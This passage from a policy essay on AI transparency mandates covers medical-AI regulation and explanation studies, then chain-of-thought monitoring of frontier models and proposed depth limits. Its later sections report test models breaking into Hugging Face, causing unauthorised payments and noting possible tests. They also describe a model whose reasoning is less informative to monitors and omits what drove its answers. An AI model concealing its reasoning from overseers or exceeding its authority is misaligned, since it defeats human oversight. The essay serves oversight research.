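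In 2020 a Dutch court came closest to stopping a system because of its opacity. It struck down the legal basis for SyRI, a government program that flagged people for possible welfare fraud, partly because neither the public nor the court could check how the program worked. The court relied on the European Convention on Human Rights rather than the GDPR. The government had chosen to keep the risk model secret, so a simple scorecard kept secret in the same way would have faced the same objection.

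At least one important model became easier to inspect. In 2025 SCHUFA announced a new credit score based on 12 published criteria, with points that consumers can add up themselves. After years of public criticism, SCHUFA had already begun promising more transparency before the Court's judgment, so the law was probably only part of the reason.

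## Medical software: whether being able to inspect a system makes it safer

If a mandate backfires and leaves a firm with a system that is harder to inspect, people are less safe only if inspection had been catching faults. Researchers can test this more easily in medicine than in lending. They can give doctors cases with known diagnoses, show some of the doctors an explanation of the AI's advice, and count each group's mistakes. In lending, nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

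### How opaque devices reach the market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices can be sold. By September 2026 it had authorised 1,614 that use AI, 1,230 of them in radiology, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). None uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

Nearly all of these devices, 1,553 of them, took a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. For example, a company with a neural network that marks possible tumours on mammograms might run it on several hundred scans with known biopsy results, then report how many tumours it found and how often it raised a false alarm. If the results match those of an older product, the FDA can clear the network even though nobody knows which patterns in the image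 it relies on.

The FDA does expect some transparency, but a company can provide it without understanding how its network works. In 2024 the agency agreed with its British and Canadian counterparts on the principle that makers should tell users about a device's intended use, development, performance "and, when available, logic". In draft guidance from January 2025, it asked makers to describe their data, the device's performance for different groups of patients, and its known limits.

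Evidence of how well medical AI devices perform is often limited. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined devices authorised up to December 2025 and could link only 34 to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. A device without such a trial may still have passed tests on stored scans, which is probably enough for software that only measures the size of an organ. But because so few devices have had prospective trials, the alternative to inspecting a device is usually a test on old data, where some faults don't show up.

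The FDA has refused to accept openness in place of its own premarket review. The Australian company Harrison.ai asked it to let manufacturers with a cleared radiology product skip 510(k) review for related software if they monitored the software after sale, published information about it and trained its users. *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026) reports that the FDA rejected the request in a final order in September 2026.

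The FDA seems likely to treat generative AI in a similar way. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes proposals that rely on performance tests, clinical validation and monitoring after release, with stricter checks where software influences a decision more strongly or a wrong answer could do more harm. A device maker would have to evaluate its finished product even if it built on another company's model. That company could choose to file information about its model with the FDA but would not have to keep the model's reasoning readable. The FDA published its discussion paper in August to collect comments, and the proposals are not yet policy.

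### The exception for software that clinicians can check

Some decision software doesn't need FDA clearance at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took certain programs out of the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions that a program has to meet:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
- It works with medical information, such as test results and treatment guidelines.
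- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

A program could qualify if it suggested three antibiotics for pneumonia and showed the guideline and the patient's allergies behind each suggestion. It would fail the last condition if it named a drug without giving a reason.

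The Act therefore rewards inspectability without requiring it. A firm can still sell an opaque program, but it has to go through the FDA first. To avoid device regulation, a medical software firm has to make its product easier to check, whereas a bank could try to avoid European data protection rules on automated decisions by adding a token reviewer and leaving its model unchanged.

But the firm also avoids the FDA's check on whether the software works. If clinicians who can review the basis of the advice still don't catch its errors, patients lose the protection of that check and gain little. They could then be less safe than if the law had ignored inspectability. So the exception depends on clinicians being good at spotting bad advice when they can see the reasons for it.

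### How the FDA loosened the conditions

The FDA interpreted the exception narrowly in September 2022 and more generously in January 2026.

| Question | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| May the software give one recommendation instead of a list? | No, that makes it a device | The FDA won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| May it give a patient's risk of a disease? | No | The FDA won't enforce the rules in some cases, such as future heart risk based on weight, smoking and routine tests |
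| May it guide urgent decisions? | No | No |
| What should the developer tell clinicians about the algorithm? | A summary of its logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, which "could include" the logic or methods |

The 2022 answers come from the earlier version of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*. In it, the FDA reasoned that people tend to accept a single answer from a computer without looking further, especially when they are in a hurry. The FDA still holds that view about urgent decisions. A program that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours remains a device, because a doctor would have no time to review the reasons for its prediction.

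Both versions list machine learning among the methods a summary might name, so neither rules out an opaque model. The 2026 version still recommends that developers describe their data and validation results and give clinicians relevant facts about the patient. But it also advises developers to avoid "information overload", which they could use to justify leaving out almost anything complicated.

Developers' lawyers disliked the 2022 version. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* argues that the Act covers any software that supports or provides recommendations, and that the FDA had no basis for excluding risk scores. In BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*, the lawyer Brad Thompson said the guidance handcuffed developers and the doctors who use their products. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) recalls that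 the 2022 disclosure requirements seemed "virtually impossible to meet", partly because developers wanted to protect trade secrets.

The 2026 version drew much less protest, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. Gonzalez and Newberger call the lighter disclosure a welcome change for companies with complex algorithms but worry that unvalidated risk scores could now harm patients. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise developers who want to stay outside device regulation to invest above all in labelling and "user interface transparency".

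A firm can follow that advice by rewriting its label and redesigning its screens, without changing the model. The result might be clearer software or only formal compliance. Nobody has counted how many firms changed a model to qualify, and most accounts of how developers reacted come from lawyers who advise them.

### Labels for the AI in health records

Hospitals also get decision software through their electronic health record systems, which a different federal office, ONC, certifies. Since the end of 2024, ONC has required these systems to show users plain-language facts, which it calls source attributes, about the decision tools they supply. The source attributes listed in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) are who developed and funded the tool, what it is for, which uses are out of scope, and what data the developer trained and tested it on. The California Attorney General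 (2026) compares these disclosures to a nutrition label.

A sepsis warning system shows the uses and limits of such a label. Epic, a large supplier of health-record software, provided the system to hundreds of American hospitals. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The system missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic's own figures had been much better, so a label that repeated them would have been falsely reassuring. But a label that also listed any independent tests could have prompted hospitals to run their own, which is how the Michigan team found the problem.

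ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposal would drop the requirement for these labels on AI tools, along with 34 of the 60 criteria that health-record systems have to meet. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The change would take effect only with a final rule, which ONC had not issued as of August 2026.

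### The case against requiring explanations

Philosophers and doctors who oppose requiring explanations also argue mainly that the benefit is unproven. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors have never insisted on understanding their tools. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. They use both drugs because they work. London would apply the same standard to AI, requiring evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for a specific use but not an explanation of how it works.

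He also warns that a convincing explanation can make people less careful about evidence, as a trial of heart drugs shows. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack often come before sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The reasoning made sense, and the drugs did suppress the irregular beats. But when researchers compared two of the drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo.

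The comparison with drugs has a weakness, though. Regulators usually require large trials before a drug goes on sale, but few AI devices have had such trials. An aspirin tablet also works in much the same way in every hospital, while a network can fail when a hospital buys a new scanner. London's argument is therefore strongest for the few devices that have been tested in large trials.

In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), Boris Babic, Sara Gerke and two co-authors argue that post-hoc explanations give doctors a false sense of understanding, because the explanations come from a second program that only imitates the first. The explanations can also be unstable, giving different reasons for the same prediction in two nearly identical patients. Babic and his co-authors would have regulators focus on safety and effectiveness rather than explanations, with more clinical trials.

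Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues make a similar case about heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a network. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), they describe a network that finds pneumonia on a chest X-ray. The heat map may highlight part of a lung, but it can't show whether the network responded to fluid, the edge of the heart or a meaningless texture in the same place. A doctor who sees fluid there will naturally assume that the network responded to it too. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough testing, including on patients from other hospitals, but still think explanation tools can help developers and auditors look for problems across many cases.

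Rudin agrees with much of this criticism, which is why she would replace opaque models with inherently interpretable ones. She helped develop one, a score called 2HELPS2B that predicts seizures in hospital patients. A specialist looks for several warning patterns in a recording of the patient's brain waves, gives points for each, and adds a point for a past seizure. The risk of a seizure is about 5% with a total of 0 and about 50% with a total of 3. A colleague who doubts the result can see which pattern to check again.

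This answers Babic and his co-authors, since there is no gap between the model and its explanation. It doesn't fully answer London, because a transparent score can still be wrong. The score also works only after a specialist has turned the recording into a short list of patterns. Rudin's group has also built image models. One judges a breast mass by comparing parts of it with parts of earlier cases, and the group reported that it was about as accurate as an opaque network. The remaining question is whether people who can see how a model works are better at noticing when it is wrong.

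### What explanations do for the person using the software

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians in a 2023 *JAMA* study. Each clinician read short accounts of patients with sudden breathing failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some patients they had advice from an ordinary AI model, and for others from a deliberately biased one. One biased model diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps, which should have revealed that a biased model was basing its diagnoses on the wrong things.

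Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how far the advice moved that figure, in percentage points.

| | Advice alone | Advice with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Biased advice lowered the clinicians' performance by eleven points, and the heat maps recovered about two of those, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that AI models could be biased in this systematic way, so training might have helped them use the maps.

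Taken at face value, the figures suggest that heat maps help modestly. Clinicians without heat maps would do better to ignore the AI if biased advice affected more than 20% of cases, and heat maps raise that threshold to about 33%. But a hospital that knew a third of the AI's advice was biased would switch it off, and the heat maps did little to help anyone detect the bias.

Explanations can also make people accept good and bad advice alike. Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 doctors AI advice on chest X-rays, explained either by marking the suspicious area on the patient's image or by comparing the image with earlier cases. The marked area made correct advice more persuasive, and doctors who saw it were right 93% of the time, compared with 85% for the others. It gave no protection when the advice was wrong, and the two groups were then right only 24% and 26% of the time, respectively.

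Studies that leave out cases where the AI is wrong can therefore make explanations look safer than they are. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers tested only cases in which the AI was correct. Anything that made participants more willing to agree with the AI would have raised their scores.

Explaining an AI's predictions can add very little, even for experts. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had an explanation. The last gain, 0.8 percentage points, could easily be chance. It may also have come from extra time to think, because the surgeons always saw the explanation last. The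 review rated only about one study in six at low risk of bias.

These experiments mostly used post-hoc explanations, so they don't rule out Rudin's view. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested models that people could read completely. Across several experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple linear model. Some saw the weight it gave each fact, such as floor area, and others saw only its estimate.

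People who saw a model with just two weights were better at predicting its price estimate for a new apartment, so they understood it. But they didn't follow its estimates more closely when that would have helped them. The model badly overpriced an odd apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and people who could see the weights were worse at correcting the error than people who couldn't, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them from how strange the apartment was.

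The participants were members of the public with little at stake. A doctor who uses the same score every week might learn its weak points. Even so, the experiment is evidence against the idea that anyone who can see how a model works will notice its mistakes, and it lends some support to the FDA's advice about information overload.

Doctors trained to use AI can also miss errors in fluent, plausible advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors advice from ChatGPT on six cases. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice had no errors. The trial didn't compare advice with and without reasons, so it doesn't show whether reasons help doctors catch errors.

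Some other evidence suggests that AI explanations can help people correct mistakes. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports with help from an AI. When both they and the AI had been wrong, seeing the AI's explanation led some of them to the right answer. Even a flawed explanation can apparently prompt people to reconsider, at least when they have time and no patient is waiting.

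Regulators could test directly whether doctors use an AI's reasons to judge its advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a trial design in which doctors first see an AI's suggested insulin dose and then an explanation whose reasons have been secretly shuffled. If doctors decide the same way with real reasons and shuffled ones, they aren't relying on the reasons. The FDA already notes that some developers may need usability tests to show that clinicians can review a recommendation. It could ask for a shuffled-reasons test before letting a product use the Cures Act exception.

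### Finding a fault before release

Unlike doctors at the bedside, investigators can inspect a model across thousands of cases to study what it has learned in general, and they can do this before any patient depends on it.

The best-known example comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Rich Caruana and colleagues, 2015) reports that a neural network made the most accurate predictions. But another model, which learned readable rules from the same records, included a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

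Any doctor could see the danger. Asthma makes pneumonia worse, so the hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra care saved many of them. Suppose 5% of asthma patients died with that care and 15% would have died without it. A hospital that trusted the prediction and sent 1,000 of them home would cause about 100 extra deaths.

Testing on more records from the same hospitals wouldn't have revealed this fault. The asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care and mostly survived, so the prediction would have looked correct. A prospective trial might have exposed the fault, but only by putting patients at risk. Reading the rules exposed it with almost no effort. This is a strong argument against relying on performance alone, since few AI devices have been tested in prospective trials.

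The project's researchers chose a less accurate but readable model over the neural network because they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. Critics of mandates object to this loss of accuracy, but here it was probably worth accepting. Caruana and colleagues later showed that it was no longer necessary. On about 14,000 pneumonia patients, their newer readable model predicted deaths slightly better than an opaque random forest. The readable model had learned the same false lesson about asthma, but they could see and remove it.

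Post-hoc tools can help investigators too. Alex DeGrave and colleagues (2021) used them to examine networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. They found that the networks relied partly on text markers and the position of patients' shoulders, which happened to differ between the hospitals that supplied the images. The networks also did much worse on images from elsewhere, so an outside performance test would have revealed a problem, but the tools also identified the cause, which a developer needs to know to fix it.

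Post-hoc tools are less dependable when nobody knows what to look for. Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained image models to rely on false clues, then checked whether the tools would expose them. The tools were ineffective when the investigator didn't already know the clue, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some tools also pointed to false clues that a model wasn't using. An inspector who relied only on such tools could approve a faulty system or reject a sound one.

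The asthma rule was easier to catch because it was written in terms doctors use and contradicted something they already knew. The investigators found it by reading a simpler model trained on the same data, without inspecting the neural network itself. A regulator could ask a company that sells an opaque medical model to train a simpler one on the same data and have specialists review it. The company could still sell the more accurate opaque model, but the review could miss faults that only that model had learned.

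The Cures Act exception relies on individual clinicians to check the software, but they are poorly placed to detect some of its errors. A clinician treating one patient can check whether the software has the right blood pressure and cites the right guideline, but she can't tell from that case whether it underestimates the risk for every asthma patient. Finding that error requires examining results from many patients, and a product that qualifies for the exception can reach hospitals without the FDA having done so.

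## Frontier models: hidden reasoning without a mandate, and whether a rule could limit it

Doctors caught the dangerous asthma rule because they could read it. Nobody can read a frontier model's network that way, so developers and outside evaluators rely on the closest substitute, the model's written reasoning. No law requires developers to keep that reasoning informative. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning had become a much poorer guide to what the model was doing.

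### What researchers asked of developers in 2025

About forty researchers, including several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed the July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, though not on behalf of their employers. They expected hard tasks to keep forcing models to write down their reasoning. On easier tasks, however, writing it out is only a habit, and training could remove it without making a model less capable.

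They asked developers to create tests of monitorability and publish the results in each model's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release). They also asked developers to consider those results when deciding what to train and release. For example, if a model became harder to monitor partway through training, its developer might go back to an earlier version. A developer that chose a design without readable reasoning could explain the decision in the system card.

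The researchers thought a developer might reasonably accept slightly lower monitorability if training the reasoning directly made the model behave much better. They also proposed no minimum monitorability score, so a developer could follow all their advice and still release a model that was very hard to monitor.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The dispute began on 1 September 2026, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. The article reported that a technique behind Astra's better performance would also make less of the thinking visible in Astra and similar models. The technique was recurrent depth, or looping.

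Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", Gizmodo reported. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed to an incident that July, when OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators had reconstructed what happened largely by reading the models' chains of thought.

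Several of the experts Kahn consulted worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied the next day that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He wrote that OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, were within a factor of two of GPT-4, a 2023 model, in computational depth. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but said the reasons didn't depend on architecture. Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper, and TNW (2026) remarked that people on both sides had worked on it.

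Outsiders can't check his figure of "within a factor of two" of GPT-4's depth, because OpenAI has never published that depth. Pachocki didn't deny that Astra used looping, but Davies and Bearman, whose review runs to mid-October, write that OpenAI hadn't categorically confirmed it either. The 2025 paper had suggested explaining such choices in the system card, but only for designs without a monitorable chain of thought, and Astra still has a chain of thought.

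### What OpenAI found when it tested Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. In the tests, Astra carries out a task while a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did. For example, the testers may add a hint to the task, and the monitor has to work out whether the hint changed Astra's answer.

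The score multiplies two success rates. If a monitor catches 80% of the cases it should catch and clears 90% of the rest, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything clears nothing, so it scores zero.

| What the monitor could see | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor |
|---|---|
| Only the reasoning | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
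| Only actions and answers | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. It more often produced very short reasoning, or none, and left out the evidence a monitor needed. When it wrote as much as Sol, the gap closed in several tests but not all. In one set of health questions, the patient's own opinion changed Astra's answers, but the medical grounds in its reasoning seemed unrelated to that opinion.

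The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that the length of task Astra could complete without writing out its reasoning may have grown about tenfold. Astra also had more control over the reasoning it did write. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra obeyed 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In research on this ability published before Astra's release, OpenAI could still describe models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

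A model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily use that control to hide something. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could disguise its reasoning while doing a task that required written reasoning. The protection that Korbak and colleagues described seemed to hold for hard tasks, but fewer tasks were hard enough to require written reasoning.

OpenAI released Astra because other tests suggested that it behaved better than Sol. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But the monitor relied on the chain of thought, which was less informative in Astra. If it detected 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, a much smaller difference.

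Those catch rates are invented, and OpenAI has better evidence from tests of what the models did. In simulated workplaces where the models weren't told to ask the user before taking risky steps, Astra caused a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, 3.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for Sol. Astra therefore probably behaves better. But the flags are poor evidence of how much better, and Astra's reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test more often than Sol's did.

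### Why the reasoning became less useful

OpenAI was "quite confident" that changes in architecture didn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It did not say the same about Astra's shorter reasoning or its ability to work without written reasoning, and it was still investigating the causes. People often cite OpenAI as having ruled out architecture as the cause, which goes further than its statement. OpenAI did find that control grew especially during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, and that this growth went along with the ability to work without written reasoning.

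Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gave a broader explanation three days after the release. Models now talk to people, tools and other AI systems while they reason. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to keep that training from also affecting the private reasoning. Models are also getting better at thinking about and manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, also makes models much smarter even when they write nothing down.

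OpenAI found that Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. This fits the last point, but it doesn't show that pretraining was the cause.

Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is also consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly. Pachocki's figure doesn't rule this out, because if Sol had half of GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice as much, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. Separating the causes would require training two large models on the same data at different depths, which only a few companies could afford.

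Two of OpenAI's rivals have similar problems. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than an earlier version when testers used their most effective prompt. Neither result was as stark as Astra's, but similar problems at three companies suggest that there may be a common cause, possibly better pretraining.

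In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on interviews with 25 experts to map how oversight might weaken. By Astra's release, OpenAI was investigating alternatives to reading the chain of thought, such as monitoring a model's internal numbers, but it admitted it didn't know whether these efforts would be enough.

### The trend a mandate has to beat

Reasoning became less informative while developers were free to design their models as they liked. The right baseline for judging whether a mandate would backfire is therefore this decline, not the models of 2025.

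Suppose a monitor catches 80% of serious misbehaviour today and would catch only 50% in two years if lawmakers did nothing. If a mandate kept the figure at 60%, opponents could blame it for the 20-point fall, even though the figure would have been 10 points lower without it. If developers instead responded to the mandate by training their models' reasoning to look innocent, and the figure fell to 40%, the mandate would have backfired, but it would have caused only 10 points of the 40-point fall.

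The comparison also weakens the case for some mandates. If better pretraining causes most of the decline, a ban on looping might leave the figure at 50%, the same as with no rule, while developers gave up a cheaper way to train. Lawmakers could slow the decline by limiting pretraining, but that would limit capability.

OpenAI has said it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It hasn't said what the limit is. Pachocki, a senior figure at the company, also wants companies' voluntary safety commitments to become "widely mandated safety bars", which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. The difficulty is finding something measurable to base such a rule on.

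### How to count hidden steps

Depth is the most precise candidate. Counting a model's layers is an unreliable way to measure it, because engineers don't agree on what counts as a layer, so a company could change its score by describing the same model differently. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, solve this by breaking the calculation into simple operations on one or two numbers. Work done in parallel doesn't add to the depth, so adding eight numbers takes three steps, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair.

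For a function *f*, such as the one a network computes, they define

Depth(*f*) = the minimum, over all circuits *C* that compute *f*, of the longest path through *C*.

A circuit here is a complete plan of the simple operations, and its size must not grow out of proportion to the network. Without that size limit, a company could claim a low depth by imagining an enormous table that lists the right output for every possible input.

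The researchers then mark the points where a person could read what the model has produced, such as each token of its chain of thought. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one readable point and the next.

Finding the smallest possible depth of a large network is practically impossible, but any working circuit gives an upper limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 models, from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. They also published a program that estimates the upper limit in a few seconds. It needs only the architecture, so a regulator could run it before a company spent anything on training.

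Redwood Research gives a rough formula for an ordinary transformer:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ *width* + log₂ *length* + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token, and the length is the most text it can take in, measured in tokens. For a width of 8,192 and a length of 131,072, the logarithms are 13 and 17, so each layer adds 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps. If the model loops, its depth is the depth of one pass times the number of passes.

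| Design | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| 64 layers, run once | 64 × 86 | 5,504 |
| 32 layers, run twice | 32 × 86 × 2 | 5,504 |
| 32 layers, run 16 times | 32 × 86 × 16 | 44,032 |
| 32 layers, with 1,000 steps of latent reasoning in a row | 32 × 86 × 1,000 | 2,752,000 |

The first two designs have the same depth, so neither can do more hidden reasoning in sequence than the other. A ban on looping would still allow the 64-layer model and forbid the 32-layer one. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* suggests that the looped model might even be slightly easier to monitor, because using the same layers twice restricts what it can compute. A limit on depth would treat these two designs alike and would clearly separate them from the latent design, which has 500 times their depth.

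### Where to set the limit

According to Redwood Research, no open model with a written chain of thought has a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprised if any secret one had more than twice that. If lawmakers set the limit at 34,000, today's models would probably all comply, and a model that reasoned in its internal numbers for a whole answer would fail by a wide margin. But the 32-layer model in the table could still loop 12 times and stay under the limit, with a depth of 33,024.

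Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at AISI, thinks generous limits like this give little protection. He asked experts on the mathematics of circuits, who told him that a limit on depth has to be "very low" to achieve much. Mathematicians can show that very shallow circuits can't solve certain kinds of problem as the problems grow. A regulator can't use those results to determine what a particular model can work out in 5,000 steps, let alone 30,000.

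Experiments on open models support his worry. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a finding that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can complete without writing anything. At that rate, twice as many layers would multiply the length by about six. The researchers aren't confident in the exact figure, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Even so, a factor of two could matter a great deal, though it sounds reassuring in Pachocki's statement.

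A limit low enough to satisfy Irving might outlaw models that people already use. The largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, is small by frontier standards and already takes up to 11,662 steps. So it would be hard for lawmakers to guarantee, by limiting depth, that a model can't plan anything harmful in secret. A depth limit could more realistically prevent a sudden jump from thousands of hidden steps to millions.

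A rule would also have to specify how to count steps. For the Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters, Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 8,754 steps by hand and 11,268 with their program, which misses some shortcuts. Under a limit of 10,000, the model would pass by the hand count but fail by the program's. The fast program suits an early check, and a company near the limit could submit a more careful calculation.

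Even an exact count of a model's depth can mislead. Redwood Research found that two recent open models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, have unusually high depth for their number of layers. It considers Kimi-K3's figure somewhat concerning, but attributes DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to a flaw in Redwood's own definition of depth, which counts a long chain of operations that do very little computing. A strict limit on depth could therefore penalise a design that allows no more hidden reasoning than its rivals.

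### When a company can change the number of loops

Greenblatt's main objection was that Pachocki's reply would still be true if Astra's depth were adjustable and OpenAI had merely set it low. He asked whether OpenAI could make Astra run much deeper, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether that would improve its performance. He also asked whether the new design made it natural to add far more depth to the next model.

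An ordinary transformer has no such setting, because adding layers means training a different model. Lawmakers could partly close the gap by applying the limit to the greatest depth at which a model works well, whatever its current setting. Redwood Research thinks companies should mainly track the greatest depth they use in practice, but that the depth they could readily reach is also informative.

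The second figure can't be found by arithmetic alone, because an inspector would have to run the model with extra passes and see whether its answers improved. If they didn't, a little retraining might change that, and the inspector would have to decide how much retraining to try. The limit would therefore involve the same judgement about testers' effort that Hubinger considers the trickiest part of his own proposal.

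### What a depth limit would miss

If Pachocki's figure is right, a limit of twice GPT-4's depth would have allowed Astra, the model whose reasoning became much less informative.

A depth count also largely assumes that text is readable. Redwood Research counts a token as a readable point if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human writing or similar material, even if later training has made the chain of thought unintelligible. This makes the measure easy to apply, since nobody has to judge how clear the text is, but a company could meet the limit with a model that wrote gibberish.

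Even written reasoning that is clear and necessary for the task can leave things out. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports experiments on four open models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. One experiment used medical diagnoses that were too difficult for the model to make without written reasoning. The patient's sex strongly affected the model's answers, but the reasoning almost never mentioned it. A hard task forces a model to write down some of its reasoning, but that may not include the part an overseer most wants to see.

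Memory is another gap. A model that can save its internal numbers and reuse them in a later conversation can continue the same hidden reasoning indefinitely, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that its design alone sets no upper limit on depth. A rule could count depth across the whole chain of saved memories. But Redwood Research warns that separate AI agents could share some kinds of internal data while adding very little depth, so lawmakers would have to cover that communication separately.

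Developers may be able to reverse part of the decline through training. The method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trains a model so that its reasoning keeps as much information as possible about the answer that follows. The experimenters first made models harder to monitor, for instance by compressing their reasoning, and then restored much of the lost monitorability. The method also helped with undamaged models. On three sets of tests, monitors that read the reasoning became better at predicting whether the model would behave safely.

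Korbak and colleagues had warned that training the reasoning directly could make it a less faithful record, so this approach needs testing on frontier models before anyone relies on it. If it works there, developers could comply much more easily with a rule that required informative reasoning.

Developers might also get models to write more. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI might look for ways to make its models "more verbose in their chain of thought", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. There is some reason for hope, since Astra was easier to monitor when it wrote more, but the longer passages may have come from problems that needed more reasoning. A model required to reach a certain length could pad its reasoning without giving a monitor any new evidence.

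### Reporting before limiting

Nobody knows yet what depth is safe, so Redwood Research would start by having companies report their models' depth and an outside evaluator check the figures. The reports would cover internal prototypes, partly because a company can drop a bad design more easily at that stage. Redwood also wants each company to publish its counting method and apply it to open models, so readers can tell whether an unusual figure is due to the model or the method.

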